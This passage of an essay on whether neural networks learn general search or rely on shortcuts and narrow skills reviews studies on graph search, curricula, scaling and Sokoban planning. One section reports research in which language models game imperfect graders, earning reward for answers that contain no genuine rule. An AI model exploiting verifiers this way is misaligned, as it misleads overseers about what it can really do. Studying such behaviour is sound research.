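The parts of depth-first search can each help on their own. The algorithm follows links until it reaches a dead end, backs up one step, and tries a link it hasn't used yet. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn it from examples of correct moves. One part of the network gives a high score to unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network backs up only when nothing new is left. In their experiment's walk, nine moves go forward and nine go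 back, so a network that had learned only the forward moves would already get credit for half the walk. All the training graphs had the same shape with the labels shuffled, yet the network made correct moves on 300 random graphs.

The proof relies on a setup that makes learning much easier, though. Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer in advance, trained only part of the second, and chose the starting weights carefully. If the starting weights are completely uniform, the half that backs up never becomes active under one convention for computing the gradient.

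In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a network without giving it example moves. The network explores a hidden tree, sees only the node it is at, and gets a reward only if it finds the goal. An attempt ends if the network repeats a move at the same node. Suppose each node has three branches, and an untrained network picks at random between them and going back up. It would go straight to the goal one time in 4 on a tree one level deep, but only one time in 4,096 on a tree six levels deep, so on the deeper tree it would almost never get a reward to learn from.

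Yang and colleagues therefore trained in stages. They proved that the network learns from one-level trees to back out of a failed leaf and not to repeat itself, and then learns from two-level trees to back out of a branch once it has tried everything there. The resulting policy also works on deeper trees. If the goal is more often in some branches than others, and later rewards count for less, the network learns to try the more likely branches first. This is a heuristic guiding a search, much as johnswentworth described. The staging matters because it makes partial search useful at each step.

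### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many of deep learning's failures were symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. They noted related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggested that shortcuts may be common to learning systems in general. For example, a student may pass an exam by memorising past papers.

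A shortcut and a general procedure can get the same score on the training questions, in which case training doesn't directly favor either. The shortcut is usually easier to learn, because a rule based on one or two features improves the score immediately. Harder questions are meant to remove this advantage by making the shortcut fail, but they can also make the general procedure fail.

### Graph connectivity and the 3^L limit

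Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of how this happens in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained standard two-layer transformers to take a table of the direct links between nodes in a graph and predict, for every pair of nodes, whether any path joins them. The training graphs were random and had 20 nodes. On new random graphs, the transformers got every pair right almost every time. They almost never did so on graphs made of two separate 10-node chains or two separate cliques, which are groups in which every node has a link to every other. Adding layers and adjusting the training settings didn't help.

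This measure is strict, since one wrong pair out of 190 fails the whole graph. But the simple graphs should have been easy, because the longest path in either chain is 9 steps and the researchers showed that a two-layer network can handle paths of that length.

To show this, they analysed a simplified transformer that keeps the output of each layer separate. The table of direct links, with every node also linked to itself, shows which nodes are within one step of each other. Multiplying the table by itself gives the pairs within two steps. Each layer can multiply together three copies of the table it already has, which triples the number of steps covered. One layer covers 3 steps, two cover 9, and L layers cover 3^L.

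A network with L layers has a capacity of 3^L steps. Ye and colleagues proved that any such network without negative weights fails on some graph containing a shortest path of 3^L + 1 steps. The trained networks had the same limit without this restriction. Those with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively. A standard two-layer transformer also had a 9-step limit in practice.

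They also proved that, if the network treats all node labels alike, its weights split into two parts, which they call channels. The algorithmic channel does the multiplication and follows actual links. The heuristic channel uses only each node's degree, the number of links it has, and predicts a path between two nodes if both have many links. This is a good guess in a dense random graph, where most nodes belong to one large connected group. In the graph of two cliques, every node has many links, so the rule wrongly predicts a path for all 100 pairs of nodes from different cliques.

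Early in training, both channels grow because both help with easy pairs. This phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 training steps in one experiment. After that, the mix of training graphs determines which channel dominates. Suppose a two-layer network gets a graph in which two nodes are 12 steps apart. The algorithmic channel can't connect them, because it reaches only 9 steps, but the correct answer is still "connected". The network can lower its error on this pair only by strengthening the degree rule. Disconnected graphs weaken the degree rule, because it predicts paths that don't exist. If training contains many connected graphs beyond the network's capacity, the degree rule dominates. If nearly all the graphs are within capacity, the degree rule shrinks toward zero and the algorithmic channel remains.

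In this setting, questions that are too hard cause the shortcut, and the remedy is to leave them out of training. When Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer network only on graphs within its capacity, the algorithmic channel came to account for nearly all of its weights. A standard two-layer transformer trained the same way succeeded on the separate chains and did better on the cliques.

Leaving out too many of the harder graphs also fails. A one-layer network can reach 3 steps, and it did best overall when trained on graphs with paths of up to 3 steps. When trained on paths of up to 2 steps, it solved the shorter of two test chains but not the longer. With paths of up to 4 steps, it did poorly on both. A small share of graphs beyond the network's capacity did no harm, so the limit doesn't have to be exact.

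The proofs concern a simplified network on one task, and several require non-negative weights. Repeated multiplication is also a doubtful example of search, because it builds long connections out of shorter ones but never compares options. Like Gauss-Jordan elimination, it is a borderline case. It is at least a general procedure, and the study explains better than most why a network capable of such a procedure may use a heuristic instead.

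### Learning to find a path

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used a task with an explicit goal. The network receives a start node, a destination node and a randomly ordered list of one-way links between nodes, and must output the next node on a path from the start to the destination. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the network must explore from the start to distinguish the right branch from the wrong ones.

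They compared several ways of generating the graphs. In the naive version, they placed links at random, which makes large lookaheads exponentially rare. Most questions then have a lookahead of only 1 or 2, and a network can do well on them by checking which neighbour leads almost directly to the destination. In the balanced version, they made all lookaheads equally common and designed the graphs so that such heuristics wouldn't help.

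They trained the same six-layer network on 883 million examples of each version. After naive training, it was unreliable on larger lookaheads, including some that occurred in training, such as 5. After balanced training with lookaheads up to 20, it was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tried. Since the network and the number of examples were the same, this is good evidence that the training questions determine whether a network learns a general method.

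To find out what the network had learned, Saparov and colleagues disturbed individual connections and observed how the answer changed. They identified an algorithm they call path-merging. For each node, the network keeps a set of other nodes reachable from that node. If the set for node 1 contains node 3, and the set for node 3 contains node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the set for node 1. Each layer does this for all nodes in parallel, and the sets can double in size with every layer. The analysis found path-merging in the trained networks but not in a network with random weights.

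The network had more layers than its training questions required, so it didn't always merge the largest sets available. It learned only as much of the algorithm as those questions needed, which probably explains why it generalised so little beyond them. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

As the graphs grew, the chance that a training run with an eight-layer network succeeded fell close to zero. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the graphs at 31 nodes and made the networks larger. The larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but they were no faster at getting from there to the correct one. Letting the network write out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, and three layers were enough for every graph size tested. But the task still became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and larger networks used more total computation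 to learn the same thing.

### Where the two studies agree

If difficulty is measured relative to capacity, both studies favour training on questions close to the limit of what the network can do. Ye and colleagues improved training by removing the hardest graphs. Saparov and colleagues improved it by adding more hard ones, but the six-layer network had enough layers for every lookahead in its balanced training, so all the added questions were within its reach. Both studies also found that networks extend a method only slightly beyond the lengths they trained on, and that adding layers or weights doesn't fix poor training by itself.

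The two studies differ on why training fails. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of capacity, which makes the heuristic the only way to get some answers right. That explanation doesn't seem to fit the larger graphs in the other study, where making the network bigger didn't change how soon it found the correct solution. Those failures look more like a problem of reachability, in which a good solution exists but training gets stuck before finding it.

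Roy and Saparov (2025) later found in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* that the effect of network size depends on the graph. Their networks had to learn a single graph from examples of which nodes connect, without seeing its links in the question. Larger networks generalised better on grids in which every link runs in a fixed direction, but improved much less on graphs made of many separate chains. Training on larger graphs helped more than enlarging the network.

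In a grid, one node can reach another exactly when no coordinate has to decrease, so the network only has to learn each node's coordinates. Two coordinates are also enough for separate chains, although Roy and Saparov thought that chains lacked such a convenient layout. If every chain is shorter than 100 nodes, the node at position p on chain c can have the coordinates (100c + p, p − 100c). Both coordinates rise along a chain, while moving to another chain raises one and lowers the other. The short solution exists for both kinds of graph, but training finds it much more easily for grids. This supports treating Learnability as a separate premise from Compression.

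### Language models and deeper proofs

These networks were tiny and started from random weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues, including Saparov, returned to the question in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) with Qwen3-4B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning. The model receives a set of facts and rules and has to choose which of four statements follows from them. Only one statement has a complete proof. Each of the other proofs has a necessary piece missing or altered, which makes it hard to pick the answer without attempting the proofs.

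They used reinforcement learning and counted how many training steps the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on proofs up to a given depth. The number of steps grew as a power of the depth,

T ∝ D^γ,

where T is the number of steps, D is the depth, and γ depends on the rules of the logic. With simple if-then rules, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. With "and", "or", "not" and "for all" included, γ was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much training. The number of steps grew fast in the richer logic, but a power law is far less forbidding than exponential growth, and it fitted the results better.

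The order of the questions made a large difference. The team compared three schedules on the logic with "if-then" and "and".

| Training questions | γ | Training needed when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Depth rises gradually | 1.33 | About 2.5 times |
| All depths mixed evenly | 1.70 | About 3.2 times |
| Only the deepest | 2.36 | About 5.1 times |

Training only on the hardest questions was the slowest and least predictable method. When difficulty rose gradually, the model began to write long chains of reasoning at about the same stage of training, regardless of the final depth. Under the other schedules, it began to do so later and less regularly as the depth increased.

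Wang and colleagues conclude that poor long-range reasoning isn't a fundamental limit of transformers and that better training could overcome it. This is much more optimistic than the earlier graph study, but the two don't directly contradict each other, since the language model had already learned a great deal and could use written reasoning as extra computation. Still, in the richest logic, even the models trained on the deepest proofs did no better than guessing at about three times their training depth. A complete general procedure would have kept working for as long as the model had room to write.

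Training on the richest logic also raised the model's average on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks from 49.4% to 60.1%. Training on the simplest logic raised it only to about 52% before progress stopped. The model learned something that helped on unrelated questions, but the scores don't show whether that was a search procedure or better habits of checking and tracking facts.

### When every attempt fails

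With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, so some of its attempts nearly always earn a reward. Open questions offer no such floor. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, show why this matters with the formula of a common training method. Each attempt at a problem gets a score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the method turns it into an advantage,

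A = (r − m)/s,

where r is the attempt's score, m is the average score for that problem, and s is the standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the others become less likely.

If one of 16 attempts is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and the other 15 each have an advantage of about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average, so the problem has no effect on the weights, however much a search would have helped.

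Deng and colleagues got around this by giving credit for intermediate steps. They split solutions by a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, into steps and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model according to how closely its next step matched R1's. On 1,000 difficult mathematics questions, training the model to copy whole solutions made it worse, and rewarding only final answers helped slightly. Rewarding steps helped much more, and following this with ordinary reinforcement learning worked best. Because the useful steps came from the stronger model, the experiment shows how to get a model past the barrier, but it isn't evidence that difficult questions produce a general method on their own.

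### Sudden gains after staged training

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit without giving the model an expert to copy. Their main test was a programming version of Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the programming language and the puzzles, so a model couldn't have seen the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory had to accept every tape containing a particular sequence of colours. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 failed these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each.

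Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, as expected. Sun and colleagues then rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. This helped at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family.

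They call this grokking, a word that originally described networks that memorise their training data and generalise only much later. A simpler process could account for at least part of the jump. Each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each. If the model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, on average fewer than one of the 48 problems will produce a success. At 1%, about 7 will, and at 10%, about 39. Each improvement gives the model more successes to learn from, so progress can be very slow for a long time and then very fast. The model did acquire a new ability, but a sudden rise in the score isn't a sign that it switched from heuristics to search.

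Partial credit didn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program was ever completely correct. Easier puzzles could sometimes replace partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. After some basic training, practice recognising patterns in the tape prepared the model for the colour-sequence puzzles. Practice treating the tape as a number and comparing it with a threshold did not, although it was about equally difficult. A model seems to learn a method by working on problems that share parts of it, and difficulty alone is a poor guide to which problems those are.

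Sun and colleagues tested how far such learning transfers using a different task, in which the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving or rotating containers. They trained the same base model on six basic kinds of simulation and then tested it on changed problems.

| Test problems | Programs fully correct after training |
|---|---|
| Same difficulty as training | 70–85% |
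| Easy extensions | 50–75% |
| Medium extensions | 15–50% |
| Hard extensions | Below 10% |
| New combinations of practised skills | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new behaviour | Near zero |

The combinations are the most encouraging result, since the model had almost never solved them before training. But Sun and colleagues think coding makes such transfer easy, because a program can often join two pieces of simulation code without any new idea. The last row includes starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path perfectly, and a general problem solver should have had some success on that row. The results look more like a set of reusable skills than one search that the model can apply to any problem, although they come from a small model and a narrow range of tasks.

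### Questions and graders that reward shortcuts

A simple rule can sometimes answer a question that looks difficult. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied questions about what people in a story believe. A simple one asks where Anna thinks the beans are. A harder one asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks they are. On one popular dataset, a model they trained answered more than 95% of the harder questions correctly, compared with 89.5% of the simpler ones. The answer was nearly always where the object had been when the first person named in the question left the room. Choosing that location gave the right answer to 99% of the most complicated questions, without any reasoning about what the other people believed.

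Four of the eight datasets examined had serious shortcuts. After training on one of these, models with 3 and 7 billion parameters both scored above 93% on new questions from it. But their scores on a different dataset fell, from 38.5% before training to between 31% and 33% for the smaller model, and from 43.6% to about 35% for the larger. Both reinforcement learning and ordinary training on correct answers had this effect. The larger model had no advantage on the shortcut-prone questions, but it beat the smaller one by about 6 percentage points on a dataset without obvious shortcuts. On that dataset, reinforcement learning with written reasoning gave the best results and carried over better to unfamiliar questions.

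The fault can also lie in the grader. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of complexity. Each task was to find a general rule that explained a set of examples, but an imperfect grader could accept an answer that contained no such rule. Across all the models, the researchers counted 40 of these shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

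Shortcuts were rarer in the larger models of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, released in 2025. GPT-5 produced 4, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano produced 368, probably because GPT-5 could do the tasks properly. It found a genuine rule in half of the hardest quarter of the tasks, compared with 3% for nano. This resembles the graph experiments, where the network relied on the heuristic for questions beyond its capacity.

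The trend with size isn't universal, however. OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, solved almost none of the harder tasks but took no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning settings, with none at the lowest, 32 at the middle and 84 at the highest, although its accuracy also rose. Finding a shortcut can require ability and computation, so a model too weak to solve a problem may also be too weak to exploit the grader.

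Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with an imperfect grader and one with a stricter grader. With the imperfect grader, the model's reward began to exceed the amount justified by its genuine rules about halfway through training. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the stricter grader, the gap stayed close to zero. The tasks and their difficulty were the same in both runs, so the grader alone determined whether the model came to rely on the shortcut.

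Learnability is therefore false as a general claim about ever-harder questions. The evidence supports a conditional version, in which difficulty favours general procedures when the questions stay within the model's reach and shortcuts don't earn reward. Developers can keep questions within reach by raising difficulty as the model improves, as RLVE does, and by giving the model room to write out its reasoning. Preventing shortcuts from earning reward is harder, because it requires questions without hidden regularities and graders that can recognise a genuine solution, and both become harder to provide as the questions get harder.

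## Whether larger networks keep adding narrow skills

When developers want a model to answer more varied and more difficult questions, they usually make it larger. If the argument for learned search is right, the larger network will come to rely on one general procedure. On a rival account, it does better mainly because it has learned more separate skills, including rarer ones, and making it larger does not merge them. A network could then answer almost any question without relying on one general procedure.

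The rival account began as an explanation of scaling laws. A language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls smoothly and predictably as models get larger, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that both patterns arise because networks learn skills in separate chunks.

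### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text requires a very large number of separate units of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first. They also assume that the kth most common quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to

k^(−(α+1)).

If α is 0.5, for example, the hundredth quantum is useful a thousandth as often as the first.

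Suppose a missing quantum adds the same amount of loss to every prediction that needs it. Once a network has learned the first n quanta, the remaining loss is proportional to the combined frequency of all the others. Adding up that tail gives

remaining loss ∝ n^(−α),

where the remaining loss excludes the part that no model could ever remove. To halve it, the network has to multiply its number of quanta by 2^(1/α). That means 4 times as many quanta if α is 0.5, and 1,024 times as many if α is 0.1.

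If every quantum uses the same number of weights, the network has to grow by the same factor. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 across six models from Pythia, a family of open language models, though a seventh, larger model didn't fit the trend. With that exponent, halving the loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights.

In one test of the mechanism, a small network trained on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. For each task, it had to compute whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The network learned each task quite suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, but its average loss fell smoothly. This is good evidence that many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve.

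The evidence that real text works this way is less clear. On most tokens, the Pythia models improved at several different sizes, so Michaud and colleagues suggested that these predictions depend on several quanta at once. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it can explain a sudden improvement by one quantum and a gradual improvement by many. Michaud and colleagues also automatically grouped a language model's predictions into candidate skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the expected power law.

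### Later versions of the model

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem*, turned the idea into equations they could solve exactly. After fitting one number to the first skill, they predicted when a small network would learn the next four. They defined the skills so that no two were active on the same input. This makes the equations solvable but rules out any sharing between skills.

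Skills can still affect each other by competing for updates. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long, and most of its progress came after the network had finished learning the common one. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because the common task dominates the direction of each update until the network has learned it.

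*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) suggests that a given type of network may be unable to express some skills, however often they appear in the training data. It shows that a more expressive type should then learn more skills with the same number of weights and tokens. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) considers models trained repeatedly on the same text. Repetition doesn't supply new examples of rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text there is.

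These versions mostly treat each skill as a separate contribution to the loss. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the original model for leaving out how skills depend on one another and combine. That omission is important here, since a general search would be useful because other skills could use it.

### Why larger networks keep rare skills

The most detailed evidence for the rival account comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026). In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, they studied why a small network fails to learn some tasks even when it could represent the solution. They trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, which involve predicting numbers from other numbers. Each task depends on its own set of features, some more important than others, and a network of width N has room for N features in total.

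They proved that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, where

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%. Within each task, the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only the common task's first four. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's most important feature.

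The experiments matched the proof closely. Narrow networks learned only the common tasks, and wider ones also learned the rare ones. Training for up to ten times longer didn't help the narrow networks.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to interference between tasks. A task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. A narrow network lacks room for everything the common tasks require, so their updates stay large and overwrite what it has just learned from a rare example. A wide network soon learns most of the features the common tasks need, so their updates shrink and its progress on the rare task lasts until the next example arrives.

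One experiment withheld a rare task for up to about 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied many examples at once to keep the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks improved briefly after each batch and then forgot, while wide networks kept much of what they had learned and built on it in the next batch.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models, with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted two invented tasks into this text, using 100 randomly chosen tokens as symbols. One task was to compare two symbols by a hidden order. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face. The tasks appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches.

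Larger models could learn the tasks from much less frequent examples than smaller models could. With the overall frequency fixed, longer gaps between examples made learning worse, as in the synthetic experiments. In the 20-million-weight model, updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the comparison task, while in the billion-weight model they were almost unrelated to that direction.

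The claim that only larger models learn *complex* tasks rests more on the synthetic experiments than on the language models, where Huang and colleagues varied only frequency because they found the complexity of a natural task hard to define. They also describe their account as incomplete, since larger models may differ in what they can represent and in how efficiently they use data. Still, their results are strong evidence that a larger network retains rare skills that a smaller one keeps losing, and they fit the earlier finding that wider networks memorise more.

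### Heuristics inside arithmetic

Arithmetic is a useful place to look for narrow rules because a short general procedure exists and training text contains many examples. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, as they answered problems such as "226 − 68 =" without written reasoning. To find which neurons mattered, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed.

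In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the later layers were enough to produce the right answers to arithmetic questions, and 91% of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some possible answers, and a correct answer such as 158 gets the highest score because many neurons raise it at once.

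Nikankin and colleagues checked this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. They also looked at one Pythia model at earlier stages of its training. The same kind of rules already produced most of the model's correct answers when it first became good at arithmetic, and the researchers found no sign of a competing algorithm at any later stage.

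This counts against the Simplicity bias premise, at least for a single forward pass. The models could have learned a compact method for addition but seem to have accumulated rules instead. However, these models process a number such as 226 as one token, so their input lacks the separate digits that the school method uses. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the categories of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, which could make an unfamiliar algorithm look like a collection of heuristics.

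In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did find something like an algorithm, and two of their three models were the same ones. They report that the models represent each number as a point on a helix. The point's position along the helix reflects the number's size, and its angles on several dials reflect properties such as the last digit. To add two numbers, the model combines their rotations. For example, on a dial with ten positions, moving 5 places forward from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12.

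When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix from the model's internal state, addition suffered about as much as when they removed the whole state. They also described individual neurons' activity in terms of the helix. A neuron that seems to follow a rule for "answers ending in 8" might therefore be one part of a larger calculation. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) likewise describes separate groups of neurons for each digit of the answer and interprets them as a structured process rather than mere heuristics.

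The two interpretations may describe the same machinery at different levels. Either way, the dispute has little bearing on search, because addition can be done by a direct method that doesn't require it.

### How far the same rules carry over

A model can use the same collection of narrow rules for problems in different formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same arithmetic as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model failed in one format, they copied in the activity of these neurons from a successful attempt in another. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

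That result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the successful attempt used the same numbers, so the copied activity may have contained the answer. But Naganna and colleagues also showed that switching off the shared neurons impaired arithmetic in every format. The rules in these models seem to perform narrow computations that apply fairly generally.

Sharing is much weaker when the numbers are spelled out. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. For each format, they identified the 1% of units that mattered most to the model's answers. By chance, two such sets would share about 1% of their units.

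| Format | Median accuracy | Share of units in common with numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals (44 + 22) | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | About 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | About 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | About 13% |

Models whose English and numeral circuits overlapped more did better on the English problems. When a model made little use of its numeral circuit on a problem, it almost always got the answer wrong. Using the circuit made success more likely but didn't guarantee it. So the models often failed to apply a useful procedure they already had when a problem came in a different form, which is a serious difficulty for Unity. If a model can't reliably reuse addition when the numbers are written as words, there's less reason to expect it to reuse a search across routes and proofs. These were base models answering directly, though, and written reasoning would let a model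 convert the words to numerals first.

The separation seems to be greater across subjects. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compared circuits for language tasks with circuits for arithmetic tasks in models including Qwen3-8B. The two groups of circuits remained largely separate when the researchers doubled the size of the circuits and when they chose the smallest circuit that could do each task. This counts against the idea that one mechanism does everything, but it doesn't test Unity, because these tasks don't need search.

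### Why shared routines could come first

A larger network can keep adding narrow skills and still learn a unified search. The rival account relies on the rule that networks learn the most frequently useful things first, and this rule could even favour unified search. Suppose 200 kinds of question each make up one in 10,000 examples, and all of them need the same search routine. The routine is then useful in 2% of the data, so under this rule the network should learn it before any of the 200 specialised skills that depend on it.

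Huang and colleagues designed their synthetic tasks so that no two shared a feature. Each feature's utility therefore depended on only one task, and the experiments can't show whether networks unify their skills. Their proof, however, ranks features by their total utility across all tasks. If 20 tasks that each made up 1% of the data all relied on one feature of importance 1, its utility would be 0.2, instead of the 0.01 it would have if only one of those tasks used it. It would then rank above the main feature of a task that made up 15% of the data.

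Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build sharing into the quantization model. They define the demand for a computation as the share of all examples that require it. They also consider its conditional complexity, meaning how hard it is to learn given what the network can already do. A network that has learned to square numbers, for example, can compute x⁸ by squaring three times, which may be much easier than learning x⁸ from nothing. The network should next learn whichever available computation has the highest

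priority = demand / conditional complexity.

In the example of the 200 kinds of question, the shared routine has 20 times the demand of a narrow skill that is useful in 0.1% of the data, so the network learns the routine first unless it is more than 20 times as hard to learn. Search could easily be that hard, because its conditional complexity may be very high until several of its parts are in place. The network would learn narrow skills in the meantime, but some of them may be parts of a search, and learning those would make the rest of the search easier to learn.

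Minniti and colleagues also found that networks don't always favor a shared routine. They trained networks on logical tasks in which the answer to a "parent" task could help with a "child" task. When the child tasks were only slightly more common than the parents, the networks learned the parents first, as expected if they were reusing the results. When the tasks were the same but the child tasks were five times as common as the parents, the networks learned most of the child tasks first, apparently by direct shortcuts. Training mostly on questions that require finished answers might therefore discourage reuse, although these experiments used small artificial tasks and only three runs per setting.

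Another experiment shows that a network can fail to learn a short general procedure. Minniti and colleagues trained a transformer to turn numerals into English words, using only 300 examples. It got 84.9% of new numbers right, but only 61.7% of those with gaps of zeros, such as 3002. When they trained the same type of transformer with additional targets based on the steps of a short program, it got 94.7% of new numbers right and 89.0% of those with gaps of zeros. The transformer could represent the better procedure but didn't learn it from 300 answers alone.

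The priority formula also doesn't specify which routines will be in high demand. Minniti and colleagues suggest that language models would make wide use of a routine for identifying noun phrases. Most next-token predictions probably require no search, so training on ordinary text may create little demand for it. Reinforcement learning on difficult problems should create much more, if the same kind of search helps with many of them.

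### General skills among narrow ones

The number of skills a network learns does not measure how general each one is. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum broadly enough to include a module that carries out an algorithm, so a complete route-finder could be a single quantum. It would be one among many thousands, and the drop in overall loss when the network learned it might be barely visible.

In the OLMo experiments, the larger models learned a rare skill that was also general within its task. They did well on pairs of symbols that had not appeared in training, so they had learned the structure of the task as well as the examples. For modular addition, this happened only in larger models that saw the task relatively often. Huang and colleagues suggest that remembering individual examples for longer helps a network discover what they have in common. If so, extra room for memorisation can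 sometimes help a network generalise.

Some evidence also suggests that networks share more of their internal features as they grow. Anthropic compared how Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model represent the same ideas in different languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did. This is evidence of shared concepts rather than shared search, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that larger networks only add separate pieces.

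A network that searched would still need many heuristics to guide it, so a large model should contain thousands of them under either account. The accounts differ on rare problems that need search. If each of these problems depends on its own skill, a growing network should learn them one by one, largely in order of frequency. If they all depend on one search procedure, many should improve at about the same time, including some too rare for the network to have learned separately.

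## Search found inside trained networks, and whether it is unified

A few trained networks contain search, or something close to it. The best evidence comes from a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, because researchers can follow its planning almost weight by weight. The evidence from chess networks and language models is less complete. Few experiments directly test whether any network uses the same search for unrelated kinds of problem.

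### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast exact method for every level is very unlikely to exist. This makes Sokoban a better place to look for search than the regression and counting tasks in the diversity experiments, where a short formula was enough.

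In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, without search code or a model of the rules. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's internal activity than when given the board alone.

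Together, these predictions usually formed connected paths across the board from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first formed a shorter route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was impossible. Bush and colleagues could also make the network carry out a different plan by editing its internal activity.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* explains how a network of the same type builds such plans. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels, which store future moves. A high number for a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. Some channels hold moves for much later, so the network can store plans for two boxes that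 will cross the same square at different times.

Small grids of weights, called kernels, update each square from the squares around it. Together they build a plan as follows.

1. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board. They mark the first squares of possible paths next to each box and each target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these fragments square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour straight lines, so a path tends to turn only where it can't continue.
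3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop paths from running through them.
4. The extension kernels also carry negative values back along a path. This erases the last part of a route that leads to a dead end and lets another route take its place.
5. Where two routes compete at the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the stronger route wins.

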